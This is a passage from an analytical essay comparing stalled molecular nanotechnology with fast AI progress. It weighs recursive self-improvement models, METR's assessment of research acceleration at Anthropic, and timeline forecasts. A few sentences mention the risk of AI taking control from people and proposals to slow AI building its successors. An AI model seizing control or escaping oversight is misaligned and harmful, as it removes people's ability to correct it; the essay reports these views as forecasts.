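Kurzweil's testimony shows how the two meanings can get mixed up. He observed that electronics already counted as nanotechnology by the 100-nanometre standard, and he argued from the shrinking of components that the rest of technology would follow. He then promised cheap products of every kind, which would need something like Drexler's factories and might not have appeared even if the rest of technology had shrunk as he predicted.

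By the broad definition, nanotechnology has done well. Billions of people have received mRNA vaccines in fatty nanoparticles, and nearly everyone who uses a phone uses transistors that qualify. Harper's *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* describes how an investment bubble burst and the label faded, but the useful parts of the industry survived as tools, materials, processes and standards. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* calls such progress "evolutionary" and Drexler's proposal "radical".

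### What laboratories had built by 2026

Progress towards the radical version began with moving atoms. In 1990, Donald Eigler's group at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. The xenon atoms did not form strong chemical bonds with the nickel, so the pattern lasted only near absolute zero. In 2016, physicists in Delft stored a kilobyte of data by rearranging chlorine atoms on copper. Neither group built a solid object from the atoms it moved.

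Mechanical chemistry has to make and break strong bonds at chosen places. The most advanced work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two long-standing advocates of molecular manufacturing. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, a flat silicon chip moves over a surface dotted with upright molecules, each acting as a tip. Each molecule has three legs that grip the surface, a rigid cage, and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine.

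Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these molecules to place carbon on a silicon chip at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They first used voltage to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip at the chosen site and to remove the molecule's iodine cap. Then they set the voltage to zero and repeatedly moved the chip towards the molecule, going 50 picometres (about a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond) further each time. When the carbon pair bonded to the chip, pulling the chip back broke the pair's bond to the molecule and left the pair on the chip.

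By repeating this with fresh molecules, they arranged nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also joined new pairs to ones already on the chip, making chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side took four transfers. Of 351 recorded attempts at these steps, 327 (93%) gave the intended result. The last step had the lowest success rate, at 84%. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without an error.

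The tools usually released their atoms where the operators wanted, which answers a narrow form of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. But at a 93% success rate per step, the chance of a hundred correct steps in a row is less than one in a thousand, and Drexler's machines would need parts with far more than a hundred atoms.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon, where the same tool was harder to control. It left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed a tool for removing atoms, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of germanium beneath the pair, which made the pair harder to pull off. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence. Even with no failures in 163 attempts,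 the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.

Both teams identified their products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations. Blue and colleagues acknowledge that images alone can't show exactly how the two carbon atoms are bonded. All three papers come from the company that developed the method, so it would be valuable for another laboratory to repeat the work.

Damian Allis, a chemist at the company, had worked on the theory for more than 22 years. In a post quoted by Future Timeline (2026), he described the results as the first experimental demonstration, "to a fundamental extent", of what Drexler proposed in 1986. The claim is fair for molecular tools that place carbon, but not for mechanical chemistry in general. In 2003, researchers in Osaka had already pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, using only the force of a microscope tip.

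Researchers have built much larger structures from DNA. In 2006, Paul Rothemund at Caltech folded a long strand of viral DNA into flat shapes, using about 200 short strands as staples. Each shape contained roughly half a million atoms. In 2017, Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built DNA objects of more than 100 million atoms. In both cases, the researchers chose the sequences and matching strands bound to each other in water, without anyone placing atoms individually.

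Drexler's 1981 plan starts with designed proteins. According to *Unbounding the Future*, the chemist Bill DeGrado expected in 1989 that protein design would let researchers think about designing molecular devices within five to ten years. Designing proteins to order took longer, but David Baker shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. In 2025, his group reported enzymes designed from scratch that catalyze multi-step reactions. No one has yet used such proteins to build Drexler's tougher second generation of machines.

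| Approach | Example | Step of the proposal reached | Main steps missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving atoms with a probe | 35 xenon atoms | Putting single atoms at chosen sites | Strong bonds, solid parts |
| Mechanical chemistry | 18 carbon atoms placed; about 10 silicon atoms removed | Making and breaking bonds at chosen sites | Machine parts, reusable tools, mass production |
| Folded DNA | More than 100 million atoms | Large structures to a design | Stiff materials, mechanical placement |
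| Designed proteins | Working enzymes | First-generation molecular parts | Using them to build tougher machines |

None of these approaches has produced a factory that makes its own parts, a step that Drexler's growth estimates depend on. The Ottawa tools can't yet do even the simplest part of a factory's work unaided, since each molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms and the operators then move to a new molecule.

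### Inevitable or unfunded

Before most of the forecasts had failed, the historian of science Cyrus Mody accused nanotechnology's promoters of technological determinism (*Small, but Determined*, 2004). This is the belief that technology develops by its own internal logic, whatever people want, and that society then has to adapt to it. Mody quoted Drexler's statement in *Engines of Creation* that the emergence of assemblers "seems almost inevitable", because each step would bring the next within reach.

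Mody thought many of Drexler's opponents reasoned the same way. After 2000, researchers who wanted nanotechnology to be respectable tried to distance it from Drexler, but they kept drawing charts in which engineers' devices shrank and chemists' molecules grew until the two lines met. The National Nanotechnology Initiative called its field the next industrial revolution. People who feared the technology could sound just as certain. According to Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams*, the computer scientist Bill Joy was worried enough in 2000 to call for limits on some kinds of research.

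Mody also argued that such talk has a purpose, because convincing investors and governments that a technology is coming anyway attracts the money and people that make it more likely to come. His criticism does not address whether the machines could work, and it fits some forecasts better than others. Kurzweil told Congress that technology was "inexorably shrinking", but Drexler and his co-authors wrote in 1991 that the timing would depend on what people did with their time and resources.

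Defenders of molecular nanotechnology reply that people with resources never seriously tried to build it. In 2015, GiveWell found only a few small non-profit organisations working explicitly on atomically precise manufacturing, and little explicit attention to it from universities. The researcher Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that governments favour short-term problems. As a result, he said, fields such as DNA nanotechnology had grown "almost at random" through scattered researchers, without a plan that worked backwards from a final goal.

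The field did get some money, so the claim that it got none is too strong. In 2008, a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty about £1.7 million to attempt mechanical chemistry on diamond. His group flipped pairs of silicon atoms with a probe but built nothing from diamond. The US Department of Energy later paid for a few small projects under the name "atomically precise manufacturing". These sums are tiny compared with the $40 billion for nanotechnology in the broad sense. The paper by Blue and colleagues has more than fifty authors, all from one company, which suggests that a sustained effort helps.

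It is harder to say what more funding would have achieved. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* describes its writer's former belief that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if the United States had feared in 2001 that al-Qaeda was working on it. He later changed his mind, partly after reading about the Manhattan Project and partly because of how the world responded to COVID. Shalizi, who once believed in Drexler's vision, wrote in July 2026 that molecular technology has improved along different lines, and that this isn't because people were too stupid or conservative to follow Drexler. Even researchers Drexler inspired ended up using wetter methods, closer to ordinary chemistry. The Ottawa group is an exception, since it works in a vacuum with rigid molecules.

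Lack of funding is a better defence of the proposal than of the predicted dates. Drexler and his co-authors had argued that the expected benefits would make countries and companies compete, which would speed up the work. If the machines were late because that competition never came, the forecasters were wrong about politics and business, and extrapolating from past inventions could not have corrected that mistake.

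In 2005, Kurzweil forecast molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029, basing both on the same theory of accelerating progress. Jones observes that AI has undoubtedly made huge progress since then, while Drexler's kind of manufacturing remains largely unrealised. A general acceleration of history can't explain why AI advanced so much faster.

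## Whether the trend leads to a superintelligence

People often merge two arguments for expecting a superintelligence. One is that history has been speeding up, so another huge revolution is due. The other is that machines able to do research would speed up research, including research on better machines. The second argument doesn't depend on the historical trend, so it could be right even if the gaps between past revolutions had been getting longer.

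### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good made the second argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity combined the two arguments. He began with the acceleration of technology in the twentieth century, but he expected greater-than-human intelligence to cause the break with the past. He wrote that people can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than animals adapt by natural selection, and that minds faster than ours would outpace us in the same way.

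Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist by 2023, and said he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived after 2030. Good's missed date doesn't refute his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed.

One step in the argument is weak, though, because a machine that is better than people at design could improve on itself once, but the next improvement might be ten times harder. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and answer that it may not if ideas get harder to find or something else slows research.

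### When research feeds on itself

Kremer's loop between population and ideas broke when better technology stopped leading to more people. Software that does research could restart it, because a computer can copy a program in seconds, while raising and training a human researcher takes more than twenty years.

Let $A$ be the level of technology, in this case AI software, and $R$ the research effort. New ideas per year are

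$$\dot{A} = A^{\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

As in Kremer's equation, $\phi$ measures how much existing technology helps with the next invention. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as their number. When software does it, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so $R$ can grow in step with $A$. Replacing $R$ with $A$ gives the growth rate

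$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{\phi+\lambda-1}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ only if $\phi+\lambda$ is more than 1.

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, doubling the research effort produces 68% more ideas, and the exponents add up to 1.25. If $\lambda$ is 0.25, doubling the effort produces only 19% more ideas, and the exponents add up to 0.75. The next table shows how long technology takes to reach various multiples of its starting level in each case and, for comparison, when the exponents add up to exactly 1. The first doubling always takes a year.

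| Level of technology | Years, sum of 0.75 | Years, sum of 1 | Years, sum of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 7.3 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 24.6 | 10 | 5.2 |
| about a million | 164 | 20 | 6.1 |

With a sum of 1.25, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 6.3 years. With a sum of 0.75, each doubling takes 19% longer, so progress slows down even though software does all the research. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only about four months apart, so early figures from a real feedback loop might not show which case applied.

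Past research gives very different values for different technologies. The estimates here use figures from Bloom and colleagues and assume that $\lambda$ is 1. By the time the number of transistors on a chip had grown three-million-fold, each doubling required 18 times as much research as at the start. That makes $\phi$ about 0.8 and $\lambda + \phi$ about 1.8, far above the threshold for an explosion. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold while total factor productivity roughly tripled, which makes the sum about –1.4, far below the threshold. On these estimates, researchers could set off an explosion if their numbers grew in step with the power of chips, but not if they grew only in step with general productivity.

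For AI, the relevant values are those for AI software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses estimates by Ho and Whitfill. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill estimate the ratio $\lambda/(1-\phi)$, which is above 1 exactly when $\phi+\lambda$ is (as long as $\phi$ is below 1). Their central estimates for three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

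Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty in these estimates substantial. They also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so the estimates may not hold for automated researchers, which might all have the same blind spots.

### What could hold it up

Computing hardware is the most obvious bottleneck. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. AI software has therefore improved while its developers had more and more chips for experiments. An explosion driven by software alone would require fast improvement without a growing supply of chips, and no one has seen how fast software would improve under that constraint.

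Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence rules out such an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can sometimes predict large-scale results from small experiments, and better research might make these predictions more reliable, so the paper leaves the question open.

Some steps in AI development take a fixed amount of time, such as training a leading model, which can take three months or more. If a new generation takes nine months, including three for the training run, making everything else instantaneous would speed up progress only threefold. Tasks that only people can do also limit the speedup. If they take up a tenth of research time and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes only ten times faster. Developers might avoid the training limit by repeatedly improving an existing model, and the human limit by automating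 the remaining tasks, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Data could be another limit. In mathematics and programming, a system can generate its own attempts and check which succeed, but in biology it often has to wait for an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding faster training methods, from the broad ones that would matter to the rest of the economy. An explosion in narrow capabilities might not improve the broad ones much.

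### Progress measured from outside

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best available score had risen roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update, with data to September 2026, put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up once and has been steady since. However, the index has no natural unit, so a straight line on it could be a curve on another reasonable scale.

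METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at four to four and a half months.

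METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models had reached that length by the spring of 2026. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear answers, unlike much real research. It is also unclear what length would count as full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite length corresponds to a system that could replace a company's programmers. The measure shows very rapid improvement at programming, but it can't show how close anyone is to a superintelligence.

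### Inside Anthropic

Figures on how AI affects AI research come mostly from AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reported that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings for this second measure.

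The median OpenAI researcher was using about $600 worth of AI a day by late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February, according to a company chart described by Willison (2026).

These figures don't measure how fast research is going. If people spend most of their time deciding what to try and working out why it failed, AI could write 80% of the code and save much less than 80% of the time.

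Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes the threshold as enough acceleration to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

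METR, which had access to the private version, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. It published the main results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and including three new, unreleased models, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, at least on well-defined tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that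 faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The tests may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

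The unreleased models also help explain why the public Epoch index looks steady while Anthropic's appears to speed up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hasn't changed, apart from one jump.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. This may be a good reason, but it means outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. The most dramatic number METR collected came from informal polls, in which staff said the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave this number little weight. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto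 freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered with little effort, and that faster individuals don't speed up a whole company to the same degree.

Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this partly on a forecast, citing "what we expect from future models" as well as its overall rate of progress. The document released with its newest model, a day before the filing, said that model had probably not met the threshold.

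A week later, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the card's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model was "High" if it was as useful as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. Full automation of research fell under the higher "Critical" level.

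### Fast progress and self-sustaining progress

If new tools made every AI researcher twice as productive and nothing else changed, progress would double in speed and then stay at that speed. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement has to lead to a large enough further improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to an epidemic, which grows only if its reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes, is above 1. AI progress can be rapid while the equivalent number for AI improvements is below 1, and that number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

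METR's finding that progress has doubled therefore doesn't settle whether it can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this directly. In their model, one loop runs from better algorithms straight to further algorithms. The other runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, which then finds further algorithms. The strength of the second loop is the product of its two links. Acceleration sustains itself if

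$$\phi + \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the percentage gain in AI capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithms, and $\varepsilon_2$ is the percentage gain in new algorithms from a 1% gain in capabilities. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and the two links are 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the total is 0.9, and progress slows unless people or chips are added.

With the data they had, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9%, based on how much faster engineers said AI made them. If the index rises 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point multiplies productivity by a little over three in a year, while 15% multiplies it by seven. They concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration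 but was getting stronger.

Two of the economists describe this calibration as "very loose" and a first draft in a note for METR (2026). Its main input is doubtful because engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The gap between 9% and 15% could therefore be much wider than estimated, or already closed.

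Chan and colleagues also judged that productivity gains had not reached the threshold, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. Both papers came out before METR's assessment, which makes stronger feedback more likely. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and was not confident in this conclusion.

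Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he had delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks and wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Four such waits would take 240 to 360 days, so a law like this could slow the cycle of AI helping to build AI more than any technical bottleneck.

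### Nordhaus's tests

If automated research were about to transform the economy, signs of it might appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on climate change, proposed a set of tests in a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

His tests depend on how easily computing can replace other inputs, such as workers. If it can replace them easily, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. The economy comes to depend mostly on the input that improves fastest, and growth accelerates. If computing can't replace them, its share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, and growth is limited by the parts of the economy that improve slowest, such as haircuts, which still take a barber's time.

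An approaching singularity should therefore produce faster growth in productivity and wages, more capital for each unit of output, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a rising share of computers and software in that capital. People should also buy more of the goods that computing makes cheaper. In 2015, five of Nordhaus's seven tests went against a singularity. Capital's share of income and computing's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that they would have taken most of a century or more to reach the necessary level. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he reached the same conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

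A rough update to 2026 gives a similar result. The two tests that pointed towards a singularity now do so more strongly, because companies have spent enormous sums on AI chips and American workers' share of business income reached a record low in 2025. Total factor productivity is still growing only about half as fast as in 1920–70, and wages haven't risen sharply either.

These tests are good at detecting a singularity that builds up slowly across the whole economy, and they are good evidence that the economy has not begun to grow explosively. They would give much less warning of a singularity that began inside a few companies. The leading companies employ only thousands of people in AI research, so even if their research sped up tenfold, national statistics would hardly change at first. The tests are therefore weak evidence about AI research in 2027.

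### How far forecasts disagree

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. When researchers were asked instead about machines becoming able to fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 69-year difference between 2047 and 2116 suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

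The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end of the range. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, and released a new model with later dates that December. The Japanese editor Isshiki gave the new dates in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* as May 2031 for a system that could do nearly all programming by itself and July 2034 for superintelligence. Isshiki thought the original scenario was close to fortune-telling and recommended treating the new one as a thought experiment.

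The group's forecasts then moved earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose to keep over a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, the group member with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

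The biggest reason for the change was METR's report, which they take to imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. In response, they keep only the model runs that match METR's figure. They also extrapolate several other trends, most of which point to the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

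They were right to change their minds after such a surprise. But the methods agree partly because several rely on the same report or on other figures from the same company. The new trend had also lasted only about a year. Extrapolating it has some of the weaknesses of extrapolating the last few gaps between revolutions, though there is now a mechanism to explain why it might continue.

Others read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. These forecasters follow AI full-time and mostly consider it very dangerous, so they aren't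 a representative sample of experts. The 2023 survey was much broader, but it predates the evidence from 2025 and 2026.

### Which technology would come first

In the 1980s it seemed possible that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence. Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could build computers far smaller and faster than any existing machine, which would help engineers create artificial minds. He also expected AI to help design the assemblers, so each technology could speed up the other.

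In a 2009 essay for Edge, Bostrom emphasised the opposite route, in which a superintelligence could quickly develop other technologies that physics allows, including advanced molecular manufacturing. Chan and colleagues make a weaker claim, listing atom-by-atom manufacturing among the technologies that an intelligence explosion might bring forward by years or decades. Bostrom argued elsewhere that developing superintelligence first would be safer, because a well-behaved superintelligence could help manage the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would still leave people to face the dangers of superintelligence later.

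AI is clearly ahead of molecular nanotechnology so far, and it has advanced using ordinary chips. It has also helped with protein design, the first step of Drexler's plan. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design, shared it with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, whose AI system predicts how proteins fold.

But there are limits to what intelligence alone could do for molecular manufacturing. If stiff tools can't guide enough reactions reliably, a superintelligence can't make them do so, though it might discover this sooner or think of a different design. It would also need experiments. The Ottawa group needed hundreds of trials to learn how its tools behave. Better simulations could replace some of these trials, but no one knows how many.

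If Bostrom is right that superintelligence would come before nanotechnology, the arrival of nanotechnology would depend on it, and the two wouldn't be rival candidates for the next revolution. The gap between them would depend on how long it took to run the experiments and build the first factories.

### A ninth entry or the last one

If AI joins the list as a ninth revolution, dated from ChatGPT's release in 2022, it comes 31 years after the web. It would be another general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and people would go on inventing things. Nearly all the economic evidence to 2026 fits this description.

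Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People would no longer need to invent things, but machines would continue to do so, perhaps much faster, and the list of inventions could keep growing until they had invented everything that physics allows. Whether the gaps kept shrinking would depend on $\phi$, $\lambda$ and the bottlenecks.

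Intermediate outcomes are also possible. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general. They add that even a system superhuman at everything might not speed up technology very much, because it would still have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI could then be a superintelligence but still an ordinary ninth entry, followed by a tenth some decades later.
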